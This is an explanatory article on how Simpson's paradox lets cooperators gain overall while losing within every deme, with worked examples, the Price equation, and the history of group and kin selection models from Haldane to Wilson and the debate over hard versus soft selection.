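# Simpson's paradox and the evolution of cooperation in subdivided populations

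## How cooperators can lose in every group and gain overall

In evolutionary biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits others but puts the individual performing it at a disadvantage. It is common in nature, from microbes to mammals, which is puzzling because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. An individual that takes the benefit without cooperating should leave more descendants than one that cooperates. Bacteria provide some of the clearest examples. Many release useful molecules, such as substances that bind iron, which any nearby cell can use, including cells that make none. Making these molecules takes resources that the cell could have used to divide, so the non-producers should take over.

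Whether they do depends partly on how the population is arranged. Suppose it is divided into separate groups whose members interact and compete with one another, which population geneticists call demes. Non-producers can then gain on producers inside every deme that holds both, while producers become more common in the population as a whole. This is arithmetically possible, though it sounds like a contradiction. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and biologists have worked on versions of the idea since the 1930s.

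### Why defectors win inside a mixed deme

The standard model of the conflict is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Ribière, Abbara and Bitbol (2026), in *Promotion of cooperation in deme-structured populations with growth-merging dynamics*, use its simplest form. A cooperator bears a cost c and gives its partner a benefit b. A defector does neither. Both b and c are positive, and b is larger than c.

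| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Payoff to a defector | b | 0 |

A player gets c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. But two cooperators get b − c each and two defectors get nothing, which makes the game a dilemma.

In a well-mixed deme every individual interacts with every other. If the deme has N members, k of them cooperators, the average payoffs per interaction are

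- for a cooperator: b(k − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- for a defector: bk/(N − 1)

Subtracting a cooperator's payoff from a defector's gives the defector's lead, c + b/(N − 1). The first term is the cost that defectors avoid. The second arises because a cooperator cannot be its own partner, so in a deme with k cooperators it can draw benefits from only k − 1 of them, while a defector can draw from all k. This second term is negligible in a large deme.

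The difference in payoff between defectors and cooperators does not depend on k, the number of cooperators in the deme. Defectors have the same advantage whether cooperators are many or few. Ribière and colleagues let payoffs set growth rates, so the share of cooperators falls in every deme that contains both types.

A deme's average payoff, however, does depend on k. It equals (b − c) times the fraction of cooperators, so cooperator-rich demes grow faster. Suppose b = 10, c = 1 and each deme has 20 members. In a deme with 15 cooperators, a cooperator earns about 6.4 and a defector about 7.9. In one with 5 cooperators, a cooperator earns about 1.1 and a defector about 2.6. Defectors earn more than cooperators within each deme, but a cooperator in the first deme earns more than twice as much as a defector in the second.

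### Three demes in full

In this example, three demes start with 100 individuals each. The deme share, x_i, is the fraction of cooperators in deme i. The shares start at 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 in Demes 1, 2 and 3. After a period of growth, they fall to 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20, a loss of five percentage points in every deme. The growth factor, G_i, is a deme's final size divided by its starting size. It is 4.5 in Deme 1, 3 in Deme 2 and 1.5 in Deme 3.

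These are invented figures, from a diagram in Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, which reports an experiment that produced the effect in living bacteria. Each growth factor is six times the deme's starting share of cooperators. The head counts follow:

| | Cooperators, start → end | Defectors, start → end | Deme size, start → end | Share of cooperators, start → end | Cooperators grew | Defectors grew |
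|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deme 1 | 75 → 315 | 25 → 135 | 100 → 450 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 4.2 times | 5.4 times |
| Deme 2 | 50 → 135 | 50 → 165 | 100 → 300 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Deme 3 | 25 → 30 | 75 → 120 | 100 → 150 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| All | 150 → 480 | 150 → 420 | 300 → 900 | 0.50 → 0.533 | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |

Although defectors outgrow cooperators in every deme, cooperators grow faster across the whole population. They increase 3.2-fold, from 150 of 300 individuals to 480 of 900, while defectors increase 2.8-fold.

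The reversal comes from where the two types started. Half of all the cooperators began in Deme 1, where everyone did well, and only a sixth of the defectors did. Half of the defectors began in Deme 3, where everyone did badly. The overall growth of each type is an average over the places where its members lived:

- cooperators: ½ × 4.2 + ⅓ × 2.7 + ⅙ × 1.2 = 3.2
- defectors: ⅙ × 5.4 + ⅓ × 3.3 + ½ × 1.6 = 2.8

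Cooperating still leaves an individual with fewer descendants than defecting would. If one of the 75 cooperators in Deme 1 had been a defector instead, it would have left roughly 5.4 descendants rather than 4.2. Cooperators do well on average because they have other cooperators around them more often than defectors do.

### How growth changes the weights

The same result looks different from the side of the shares. The overall share of cooperators, X, is the average of the deme shares with each deme weighted by its size. At the start the three demes are equally large, each counts for a third, and X is 0.50. At the end Deme 1 holds 450 of the 900 individuals and counts for half, Deme 2 for a third and Deme 3 for a sixth:

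X = ½ × 0.70 + ⅓ × 0.45 + ⅙ × 0.20 = 0.533

With equal weights the final average would have been 0.45, a plain loss of five points. The new weights more than make up for it. Applied to the starting shares alone, they would have lifted X from 0.50 to 0.583. Take off the five points that cooperators lost in every deme, and 0.533 remains. (The Price equation, which has a large part in the later theory, is a general form of this split into a gain between demes and a loss within them.)

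Cooperators gain overall only if the demes grow unequally enough. With the same final share of cooperators within each deme, the overall share would have ended at 0.45 if all three demes had tripled. Growth factors of 3.9, 3 and 2.1 would have left it at exactly 0.50. So Deme 1 has to grow nearly twice as much as Deme 3 before cooperators gain anything, and in the example it grows three times as much. The overall speed of growth doesn't matter, because doubling all three factors would double every final head count and leave the shares unchanged.

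Powers, Heys and Watson (2012), in *How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations*, propose measuring group selection in natural populations by looking for a divergence between the two averages. In their example, two groups of six start with two and four cooperators. The first grows to 13 individuals, of whom 4 cooperate, and the second to 26, of whom 16 cooperate. The share of cooperators falls in both groups, so the average across groups, counted equally, drops from 50% to about 46%, but the overall share rises to 51%. A rise in the overall share would not be enough evidence alone, because a supposed cooperator might simply be the better competitor and sacrifice nothing. A fall in the average across groups rules that out. The method also avoids the need to mix the population to create a control, which in a bacterial film would change much more than which bacteria are neighbours.

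### The statistical pattern

The same arithmetic appears outside biology. Karl Pearson described the statistical phenomenon in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, but it took its name from a short paper that Edward Simpson published in 1951 (*Simpson's Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). The mathematician Colin Blyth coined the name. In *On Simpson's Paradox and the Sure-Thing Principle* (1972), he stated the paradox in terms of probabilities: an event A can be less likely given B than given not-B, even though A is at least as likely given B as given not-B both when a further condition C holds and when it does not.

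The demes fit this form if we count the population twice, before and after growth. A is "this individual is a cooperator", B is "this individual belongs to the first count", and C is the deme it comes from (two demes are enough). Within each deme, a randomly chosen individual is more likely to be a cooperator in the first count than in the second, but across all demes together it is more likely to be one in the second count.

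US wages show the same reversal. *The most misleading statistics of all, thanks to Simpson's Paradox* (Hern, 2013) reports an analysis by Floyd Norris of the New York Times in which the median weekly wage rose by 0.9% after inflation between 2000 and 2013, yet fell in each of four education groups. It fell by 7.9% for people who had not finished high school, 4.7% for high-school graduates, 7.6% for people with some college education and 1.2% for those with a degree. The overall median rose because the workforce came to include more people with degrees, who earn more, and fewer people with little schooling. Unlike demes, whose shares of the total population change through growth, the education groups changed their shares because people moved between them.

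Such reversals involve no contradiction, but people do not expect them. In a survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 12% of university students saw that an inequality holding in both subgroups does not determine whether it holds when they are combined. Reversals are also rare in data with no particular structure, occurring in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables in simulations by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman.

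Populations of cooperators and defectors are more prone to reversals than random tables are, and a theorem about reversals shows why. Cooperators can gain overall while losing in both of two demes only if the demes differ in their share of cooperators and the cooperator-rich deme makes up a larger part of the population after growth than before. Cooperation produces the second condition by itself, because cooperators make their demes grow, but it does not produce the first. If all three demes in the example had started with a cooperator share of 0.50 and each had lost five percentage points, the overall share would have ended at 0.45 no matter how large each deme had become.

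### Why the gain cannot last by itself

The overall share of cooperators is an average of the shares in each deme, weighted by deme size, so it can never exceed the share in the most cooperative deme. If that deme contains even one defector, its share of cooperators is falling, and so is the limit on how far changes in deme size can raise the overall share.

One can watch this happen by letting the example run on without any mixing between demes. Suppose that in each further round every deme again grows by six times its current share of cooperators and again loses five percentage points. (A steady loss of five points is a simplification.) The overall share then develops as follows:

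| Round | Share in Deme 1 (the ceiling) | Overall share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.548 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.480 |

The cooperators' overall share rises for two rounds and then falls, and by the fifth round it is below its starting value. By then Deme 1 makes up 92% of the population. It has little room to grow relative to the other demes, so the overall share of cooperators falls as their share within Deme 1 falls. If the demes stay isolated, defectors eventually take over every deme that had a defector among its founders, as Powers and colleagues note.

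In a deme of pure cooperators, the cooperators' share stays at 1. The deme grows faster than any mixed deme and would come to dominate the population if growth were unlimited. But once a defector arrives from outside or arises by mutation, the deme becomes mixed like the others.

Limits on growth can end the gain sooner, because demes run out of food or room and the slower-growing ones catch up in size. Ribière and colleagues followed five demes that started with 20 individuals each and could hold 1,000, with cooperator shares ranging from a tenth to nine tenths. The overall share of cooperators rose at first, while the more cooperative demes were growing faster. As all five approached 1,000, they again counted equally toward the overall share, which ended below its starting value because cooperators had lost ground within the demes. When they removed the limit and let growth continue exponentially,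 the gain kept building. That result is an approximation for weak selection, in which payoffs barely affect growth and the shares have hardly changed, so it describes only the early rise and does not show that the gain would continue indefinitely.

Cooperators keep gaining only if something breaks up the demes before their advantage disappears and the new demes again differ from one another. Suppose the 900 individuals at the end of the example mixed completely and then settled into new demes that each held exactly 53.3% cooperators. All the demes would grow equally, and the cooperator share would fall by five percentage points in each, so the overall share would drop to 48.3%, more than cancelling the earlier gain. Chuang and colleagues likewise conclude that, in their bacteria, producers persist in the long run only if some ecological process keeps forming new groups whose compositions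 vary enough. Cooperators need not recognise or seek out one another for this to happen. If only a few individuals found each deme, chance alone will give some demes many cooperators and others hardly any.

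## 1932 to 1975: the first models of altruism in temporary groups

The earliest of these models, in an appendix to *The Causes of Evolution* (1932) by the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, already relied on small groups and chance. Haldane asked how a trait could spread if it helps a group but harms the individual that has it. His answer was mostly pessimistic, but he left open what happens when groups break up and form again, and the models of the next four decades grew out of that question. In these models, cooperators are usually called altruists and defectors are called selfish individuals.

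### More cooperators but a smaller share

Haldane imagined a tribe of N members who mate at random. Altruism lowers an individual's expected number of offspring by a fraction c. It also raises everyone's expected number, by a fraction b if the whole tribe is altruistic and by bx if only a share x is. (Haldane used the letters k and K.) For small effects, the net gain in an altruist's expected number of offspring is about bx − c, so altruists increase in number as long as x is above c/b. If c is 2% and b is 8%, they increase while they make up more than a quarter of the tribe.

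A lone altruist makes up only 1/N of its tribe. If the gene for altruism is dominant, so that one copy produces the behaviour, a lone altruist has a net advantage only when b/c exceeds N. The benefit must be more than ten times the cost in a tribe of ten, and more than a thousand times the cost in a tribe of a thousand. Otherwise altruism can only get started by chance, which Haldane thought quite possible in a small tribe and very unlikely in a large one.

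Haldane also saw that altruists can increase in number while their share of the tribe falls, because selfish members get the same benefit without making the sacrifice and so multiply faster. As the tribe grows, it eventually splits. Most splits do not help the altruists, but occasionally one part takes most of them and grows faster than before, and in the end a tribe of pure altruists may appear. He considered this far more probable if tribes are small and their members rarely mate with outsiders. Even then, a mutation back to selfishness could arise and spread, and he doubted that many genes for real altruism are common in humans.

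In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963), W. D. Hamilton thought that Haldane had not put enough stress on the altruists' falling share of their tribe. If that share keeps shrinking, it eventually drops below the threshold, and then the number of altruists falls too, to zero. The only escape Hamilton could see, which Haldane had hinted at, was "some kind of periodic reassortment of the tribes" that happened to concentrate the altruists again in some of them. The later models depend on this cycle of founding, growth and mixing.

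In 1963 Hamilton proposed an explanation that did not require tribes. A gene for altruism can spread if the recipients of help are more likely than average to carry it, as relatives are. The gene spreads when rb > c, where r measures the relatedness of altruist and recipient and b is now the gain to the relative. The gain must be more than twice the altruist's loss for full siblings (r = ½), and more than four times the loss for half-siblings (r = ¼). Hamilton expected help given to neighbours regardless of kinship, such as the warning cries of birds, to evolve only where the risk is very slight and the average neighbour is not too distant a relative.

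### Mice in haystacks

A year later the British biologist John Maynard Smith modelled the reassortment of groups. He was replying to the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who had argued in 1962 that animals keep their numbers below what their food would support, for the good of the group. Such restraint would evolve by group selection, in which a trait evolves because groups that have it do better than groups that lack it. *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (Maynard Smith, 1964) lists three conditions that such a trait would need, quoted in the blog post *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012). Groups must be isolated for a time, because the restrained type dies out in mixed groups. One or a few founders must start each group, because otherwise no group would consist only of the restrained type. And a group that has eaten its own food must not immediately move in on its restrained neighbours' food.

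Maynard Smith's imaginary species of mouse meets all three. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, each haystack starts with a single fertilised female, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population and colonise new haystacks.

In a simplified version of the model, two asexual individuals found each deme. They are drawn at random from a population in which a share X are cooperators. In a mixed deme, the defectors take over completely before the deme breaks up. A deme of pure cooperators produces 1 + k times as many dispersers as any other deme, where k now measures this bonus and no longer stands for a number of cooperators.

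| Founders | Fraction of demes | Yield | Dispersers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | X² | 1 + k | all cooperators |
| One of each | 2X(1 − X) | 1 | all defectors |
| Two defectors | (1 − X)² | 1 | all defectors |

The share of cooperators among the dispersers is

X′ = (1 + k)X² / (1 + kX²)

and X′ is larger than X when (kX − 1)(1 − X) > 0, which means X > 1/k. Let pure demes yield five times as much, so that k = 4 and the threshold is 0.25. From a share of 0.30 cooperators rise to 0.33 in one cycle and 0.38 in the next. From 0.20 they fall to 0.17. Simpson's paradox occurs here in its most extreme form, since above the threshold cooperators gain overall although they vanish from every mixed deme.

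Rare cooperators fail because they hardly ever meet each other. When they make up 1% of the population, 99 out of 100 share a deme with a defector and leave no descendants. The model therefore explains how cooperation could persist once it is common, but not how it could begin.

One of Maynard Smith's own assumptions was harsher on the docile type. A mated female brings four copies of the gene into the haystack, two of her own and two from her mate, and a later instalment of ProSocial World's series (2022) explains that a single aggressive copy among the four was enough to replace the docile type completely. If the four copies are a random sample, a fraction X⁴ of haystacks stay docile, compared with X² in the simplified version. With a fivefold yield, this raises the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.87. If the yield is less than fourfold, the docile type cannot increase from any starting point.

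In an interview with Web of Stories, Maynard Smith recalled a long talk in Oxford with David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain. All four agreed that Wynne-Edwards's and Hamilton's ideas were both interesting, but that only Hamilton's were right. The term "kin selection" came out of that evening.

Writers disagree about whether Maynard Smith's haystack model tested group selection fairly. The series on ProSocial World, by the American biologist David Sloan Wilson, whose rival model appeared in 1975, calls the complete takeover of mixed haystacks by non-cooperators an especially biased assumption. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* replies that the conditions preceding the model suggest the opposite intention, because Maynard Smith chose those he thought would help group selection. Each is partly right. Isolation and few founders do help cooperators, but assuming a complete takeover makes selection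 within groups as strong as it can be and excludes cases in which cooperators decline without disappearing.

### The Price equation

Analyzing such cases requires a way to add up partial losses within demes and unequal growth between them. George Price published a general identity for this in 1970 and extended it in 1972 to populations with several levels, such as individuals within groups.

For demes that start at equal size the derivation takes a few lines. Deme i grows by the factor G_i, and its share of cooperators changes from x_i to x_i + Δx_i. Let mean( ) stand for the plain average over demes. The overall share after growth is the total number of cooperators divided by the total number of individuals:

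X + ΔX = mean(G_i(x_i + Δx_i)) / mean(G_i)

Multiplying both sides by mean(G_i) and then subtracting mean(G_i) × X gives

mean(G_i) × ΔX = [mean(G_i x_i) − mean(G_i) × X] + mean(G_i Δx_i)

Because the demes start at equal size, X is simply mean(x_i). That makes the square bracket the covariance of G_i and x_i, a measure of how closely growth and the share of cooperators rise and fall together. So

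**mean(G_i) × ΔX = cov(G_i, x_i) + mean(G_i Δx_i)**

The first term on the right is the between-deme part, and the second is the within-deme part.

In the three-deme example, the growth factors were 4.5, 3 and 1.5, the starting shares were 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and the share fell by 0.05 in every deme. The mean of G_i x_i is 1.75 and the product of the means is 3 × 0.50 = 1.50, so the covariance is 0.25. The within-deme part is −0.05 × 3 = −0.15. The two parts add up to 0.10, and dividing by the mean growth factor of 3 gives 0.033, the rise in the overall share from 0.50 to 0.533.

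The condition for Simpson's paradox follows directly. Cooperators must lose ground in every mixed deme, so that Δx_i is negative there, and the covariance must still be larger than the average loss, with each deme's loss multiplied by its growth factor:

cov(G_i, x_i) > −mean(G_i Δx_i)

When growth rises in a straight line with the share of cooperators, the covariance equals the slope of that line times the variance of the shares. In the example the slope is 6 and the variance 0.0417, which again gives 0.25. Cooperators therefore benefit when growth depends more strongly on cooperation, and when demes differ more in their share of cooperators. The equation is true of any set of numbers, so predicting whether cooperation will spread also requires a model of how the demes form and what happens in them.

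### How different random founders make the demes

Hamilton supplied a model in 1975, in *Innate Social Aptitudes of Man*. He began from a difficulty that Darwin had noticed but not resolved. Courage and self-sacrifice should lose out within a social group, but the groups with the most of them should be the most likely to survive and grow. Razib Khan writes, in a commentary also titled *Innate social aptitudes of man*, that Hamilton had by then adopted Price's method, which Hamilton admitted was simpler and more general than his own earlier derivations.

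In the model, n individuals form each group at random, interact once, reproduce and die. Their offspring join a common pool, and random samples from the pool form the next groups. The variance between such groups is easy to work out. Count each founder as 1 if it is a cooperator and 0 if it is not. A single founder's value then has variance X(1 − X), and the sum over n independent founders has variance nX(1 − X). To turn the sum into a share one divides by n, which divides the variance by n²:

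var(x_i) = X(1 − X)/n

With X = 0.50 and six founders, the variance among demes is 0.0417, the same as in the three-deme example. With 100 founders it is 0.0025, and most demes would have frequencies between 0.45 and 0.55. The rest of the variance, a fraction (n − 1)/n of the total, lies within demes, where selection favours defectors.

### Strong and weak altruism

Hamilton's cooperator gives up c and adds b to the joint number of offspring of its n − 1 companions. It gets nothing back from its own act. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma on a baseline of one offspring each, so a deme grows by 1 + (b − c)x_i. The covariance is the slope, b − c, times the variance:

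between demes: (b − c) × X(1 − X)/n

Within a deme, a defector leads a cooperator by c + b/(n − 1). G_i Δx_i equals minus this lead times x_i(1 − x_i), which under random founding averages X(1 − X)(n − 1)/n. Hence

within demes: −[(n − 1)c + b] × X(1 − X)/n

When one adds the two parts, b cancels, and what remains is −cX(1 − X). However large the benefit, cooperators decline.

This is because, under random founding, cooperators and defectors both have companions drawn at random from the population, so both receive bX on average from others. Their fitness differs only by the cost of cooperating. Demes with many cooperators do grow faster, but each cooperator counts toward its own deme's total and cannot benefit from its own help.

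The result changes if the giver shares in the benefit, as when a cell releases a substance that it can also use. If b is divided equally among all n members of the deme, the between-deme part stays the same, but a defector's lead over a cooperator in the same deme shrinks to c, because both now draw on the same pool. The sum becomes (b/n − c) × X(1 − X), so cooperators gain whenever b/n > c.

With n = 4, b = 0.6, c = 0.1 and X = 0.50, the two versions compare as follows:

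| Who receives the benefit | Between demes | Within demes | Sum | Change in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three others | +0.031 | −0.056 | −0.025 | −0.020 |
| All four, including the giver | +0.031 | −0.019 | +0.0125 | +0.010 |

Biologists call a behaviour strong altruism when the actor has fewer offspring than if it had not acted, and weak altruism when it has more but still does worse than the defectors in its group. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* credits the terms to David Sloan Wilson. An altruistic act that benefits only others is always strong altruism. When the actor shares in the benefit, the altruism is weak if its share, b/n, exceeds the cost, c, and strong if its share is less than c. The same comparison determined how Haldane's lone altruist fared, because his altruists also shared in the benefits they provided.

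Weak altruism in random groups produces Simpson's paradox from any starting share of altruists, but it may not deserve to be called altruism. *A simple explanation for altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) divides each individual's payoff into the part that comes from its own behaviour and the part that comes from the behaviour of others. A cooperator gets b/n − c from its own behaviour, and a defector gets zero. In random groups, both get the same amount from others on average, so weak altruists spread because b/n is greater than c and they gain from their own cooperation.

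In Hamilton's model, strong altruism could spread only if an individual's companions were not a random sample. Let r be the correlation between the types of two members of the same deme. A cooperator's companion is then a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)X, while a defector's companion is a cooperator with probability (1 − r)X. On average, the cooperator receives rb more than the defector and loses c, so cooperation spreads when rb > c. This is the rule of 1963, but Hamilton now read it more broadly, since it holds whatever the reason cooperators are grouped together. In a passage quoted in *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011), he wrote that kinship is "just one way" of getting the necessary association.

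Fontanari and Santos (2024) found an exception to the result for random groups in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model of temporarily formed random groups*. Hamilton's individuals reproduce asexually, but in the 2024 model every offspring has two different parents from the same group and is equally likely to inherit the behaviour of either. A lone cooperator or lone defector therefore always mates with the other type, which weakens the defectors' advantage and, in groups of two, removes it. In larger groups, strong altruism can spread even when very rare, but only under demanding conditions. With four members and a cost of 0.1, the benefit must be more than 29 times the cost, and with a cost above 0.2, no benefit is large enough for rare cooperators to spread.

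### Wilson's trait-groups

Wilson reached the same dividing line independently, in *A Theory of Group Selection*, a paper of 1975 that he reprinted in his doctoral thesis (Wilson, 1976). He objected that earlier models of group selection needed small, nearly isolated populations that often went extinct, which seemed rare in nature. Most organisms, however, already live in temporary groups. A caterpillar spends its life on one or a few plants, while the butterfly crosses whole fields. Competition, feeding and predation take place among the few individuals on the plant, which Wilson called a trait-group. (He kept the word "deme" for the whole population within which individuals disperse and mate, so his trait-groups are demes in the sense used for the three-deme example.)

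Wilson described any trait by two numbers, the effect f_d on the offspring of the individual that has it (the donor) and the effect f_r on each other member of the group. A warning cry has a negative f_d and a positive f_r. A greedy feeder has the reverse. Let v be the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups, which is var(x_i) divided by X(1 − X). Wilson's condition for a trait to spread can then be written as

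f_d > f_r(1 − nv)

| How the types are spread over groups | v | The trait spreads if |
|---|---|---|
| Every group has the same mix | 0 | f_d > f_r |
| At random | 1/n | f_d > 0 |
| Each group contains only one type | 1 | f_d + (n − 1)f_r > 0 |

In the first row, only an individual's standing relative to its neighbours counts, as in ordinary models of selection. In the last row, any trait that raises its group's total output spreads. Wilson thought natural populations fell on a continuum between these two extremes. The middle row shows weak altruism, a trait that helps its bearer a little and its neighbours a lot. Such a trait spreads in randomly formed groups, though it would lose in a population where everyone interacts with everyone.

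Wilson's illustration is a Simpson's paradox, though he did not use the name. Callers, which give warning cries, make up 75% of one group and 25% of another of equal size. Predators take a larger proportion of callers than of non-callers in each group, so the callers' share of the first falls to about two thirds. But the first group loses fewer members, and the callers' share of the whole population rises from 50% to 55%. The survivors then leave, reproduce and settle into new groups, and the gain carries over. Altruists in Wilson's model can spread without first taking over any group entirely, which Maynard Smith had thought necessary.

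Strong altruism requires more variation between groups than random founding provides. Wilson described insects whose females choose groups at random and lay e eggs each. The larvae mix freely and do not recognise their siblings, but siblings still end up in the same group, and the condition becomes f_d > −(e − 1)f_r. With 20 eggs per female, strong altruism can evolve if a larva loses less than 19 times what each neighbour gains, because 19 of its neighbours are siblings. Wilson also suggested that patchy environments might produce enough variation without kinship. Fontanari and Santos recount that other researchers soon corrected this, since strong altruism requires cooperators to group with one another, and patchiness alone is not enough. Wilson concluded in his thesis that his model allows weak altruism to evolve routinely, but that "at its strongest it becomes conceptually identical to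 kin selection". Researchers still dispute how far the model differs from kin selection.

Fontanari and Santos point out that individuals in Hamilton's model compete for parentage within their group, after the group's total output has been settled, whereas those in Wilson's compete across the whole population. In both models, when reproduction is asexual and groups form at random, selection favours weak altruism and prevents strong altruism from evolving. Both also assume hard selection, meaning that a more productive group sends out more offspring.

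### More than one generation in a deme

In both models the groups dissolve after a single generation, while Maynard Smith's groups of mice lasted for several. Fletcher and Zwick (2004), in *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups*, showed by analysis and simulation that this difference is important, because strong altruism can spread when random groups merely last longer than one generation. This held even when altruists were initially rare, when some individuals migrated between groups and when the simulations excluded groups made up only of altruists.

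In an invented example, each deme starts with two individuals drawn at random from a population that is half cooperators. Every individual leaves 2 offspring by default. A cooperator leaves 1 fewer but adds 5 in total to the offspring of the other members of its deme. On average, out of every four demes, one starts with two cooperators, two start with one of each type, and one starts with two defectors.

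| | Start | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator deme | 2 C | 12 C | 72 C |
| Each of two mixed demes | 1 C, 1 D | 1 C, 7 D | 1 C, 19 D |
| Pure defector deme | 2 D | 4 D | 8 D |
| Overall share of cooperators | 50% | 44% | 62% |

After one generation the cooperators' overall share has fallen, as Hamilton's result requires. In the second generation their share in the mixed demes falls further, from one in eight to one in twenty, but their overall share rises by far more than it fell in the first. When the demes were founded at random, cooperators and defectors had the same chance of a cooperative companion. Growth within the demes then produced an association among cooperators. After one generation 12 of the 14 cooperators live only with other cooperators, while 14 of the 18 defectors live in demes with a single cooperator and the other four live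 in demes with none.

In this example cooperators still need a starting share above 15%, because a lone cooperator leaves only one offspring, which again has no other cooperator in its deme. The threshold can disappear if a lone cooperator leaves several offspring. Suppose that individuals leave 10 offspring by default, and that cooperating reduces this by 1 and provides a benefit of 8. A cooperator paired with a defector leaves 9 offspring, fewer than the 10 left by a defector among defectors. But those 9 help one another, and after two generations the cooperator has about 103 descendants, compared with 100 for the defector among defectors. The defector paired with the cooperator has about 230, but very few defectors have such a partner while cooperators are rare.

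The same reasoning makes the haystack model less unfavorable to altruism. Wilson returned to the model in 1987 with a simulation in which single mated females found groups that grow in isolation for a set number of generations before dispersal. ProSocial World (2022) describes a version with explicit costs and benefits, in which selection within the haystack is weaker than the maximum possible. After ten generations, a group that began with one altruistic and three selfish genes might be 40% more productive than one that began with four selfish genes. Altruism can then evolve with reasonable costs and benefits, even when it starts out rare. Maynard Smith's threshold resulted largely from his assumption that mixed haystacks lose every cooperator and gain nothing from having had them.

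Staying longer in the demes stops helping cooperators once the demes are full. In the table above, another generation without mixing would raise the cooperators' share to 81%. But if every deme filled up to the same size, cooperators would survive in little more than the one deme in four that had only cooperators, and their share on leaving would be about 25%, half of what it was at the start.

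## 1953 to 1992: why it matters how much each group contributes

The models of Maynard Smith, Hamilton and Wilson all assume that a deme with twice as many offspring sends out twice as many. In reality, every deme may send out the same number, because each has room for only so many individuals, however quickly it fills. Geneticists began to work out the consequences of each rule in the 1950s, in an argument unrelated to cooperation.

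### Levene, Dempster and the order of events

In 1953 Howard Levene showed that a varied environment could preserve genetic variety if each of two types survived better in a different habitat. Everett Dempster replied in 1955 with a very similar model in which the variety disappeared.

*Implications of Habitat Choice for Protected Polymorphisms* (Ravigné, Olivieri and Dieckmann, 2004) traces the disagreement to the order of events in the life cycle. In both models, offspring scatter at random over the habitats, and their chance of surviving in a habitat depends on their type. In Levene's model, crowding then reduces the survivors in each habitat to a fixed number, whatever their type, before the survivors from all habitats come together to breed. In Dempster's model, the survivors come together before crowding reduces their number. A habitat where more offspring survive therefore contributes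 more to the next generation in Dempster's model, but not in Levene's.

Take an invented beetle with a red and a blue form, whose eggs land half in woodland and half in meadow.

| | Survival in woodland | Survival in meadow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Blue | 30% | 80% | 55% |

Under Dempster's rule only the averages count, and red replaces blue. Under Levene's rule each habitat always supplies half of the breeding adults. Blue beetles do a third as well as red ones in woodland and twice as well in meadow. While blue beetles are rare, nearly all their competitors are red, so their numbers multiply by (⅓ + 2)/2, or about 1.17, per generation. They increase because most red beetles in the meadow die, and blue beetles take their places in the meadow's half of the breeding adults. Rare red beetles would likewise increase among blue ones, so neither form disappears.

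Maynard Smith and Hoekstra (1980), in *Polymorphism in a varied environment*, derived both results from one curve. If females lay x eggs of a single type in a habitat, the number of adults that emerge is

y = vx / (1 + ax)

where v is the survival rate without crowding and a measures how strongly crowding lowers it. With few eggs, y is close to vx, so a habitat's output depends on how well its occupants survive, and Dempster's result follows. With many eggs, y levels off at v/a, the habitat's carrying capacity. Levene's result follows if this ceiling is the same for both types. But if the type that survives better also has a proportionally higher ceiling, even full habitats differ in output, and the variety disappears again. The same reasoning applies to cooperators. Their demes can keep an advantage after filling up, provided that they fill to a higher level than other demes.

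Levene's mechanism is also sensitive to how much each habitat contributes. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra calculated that a type with a 10% advantage in one habitat and a 10% disadvantage in the other coexists with its rival only if the first habitat supplies between 50% and 55% of the adults. Levene's rule also does not always protect rare types better than Dempster's. *Hard lessons for soft selection* (1984) points out that when migration is limited, a rare type that does well in the more productive habitats is usually safer under Dempster's rule, because fewer migrants enter those habitats under that rule.

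### Two meanings of hard and soft

Bruce Wallace named soft and hard selection in 1968, borrowing the terms from foreign exchange. A soft currency works inside its own country but is worth almost nothing abroad, so its value depends on the setting. As Ravigné and colleagues explain, Wallace called selection soft when an individual's fitness depends on how many others surround it and on their types, and hard when it does not. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* illustrates this with body size. Selection on size is hard if a large body simply helps an animal keep warm, but soft if animals fight over too few territories, because the size an animal needs then depends on its rivals.

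In the 1970s, Freddy Christiansen and others applied these names to the models of Levene and Dempster, and the comparison led to a second meaning. In this later sense, soft selection means that each deme contributes a fixed amount to the next generation, whatever its size or composition after growth. Under hard selection, each deme contributes in proportion to its size.

The two meanings agree in the beetle example. A beetle's chance of surviving until crowding sets in depends only on its colour and habitat. If the meadow then supplies a fixed number of adults, a blue beetle's chance of being one of them depends on how many red beetles it competes with, so selection is soft in both senses. If the number of adults can vary, a blue beetle's chance does not depend on the mix of colours, and selection is hard in both senses.

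In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector's payoff always depends on how many cooperators share its deme, so selection cannot be hard in Wallace's sense. It can still be hard in the later sense, if productive demes send out more offspring. Simpson's paradox depends on the later sense, but Wallace's remains in use. Bell, Kovach and colleagues (2021) follow Wallace in *The ecological causes and consequences of hard and soft selection*, writing that soft selection generally affects which individuals survive and reproduce, not how many. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, a study of altruism in microbes, also uses Wallace's sense, with selection becoming soft once cells compete for a limited nutrient.

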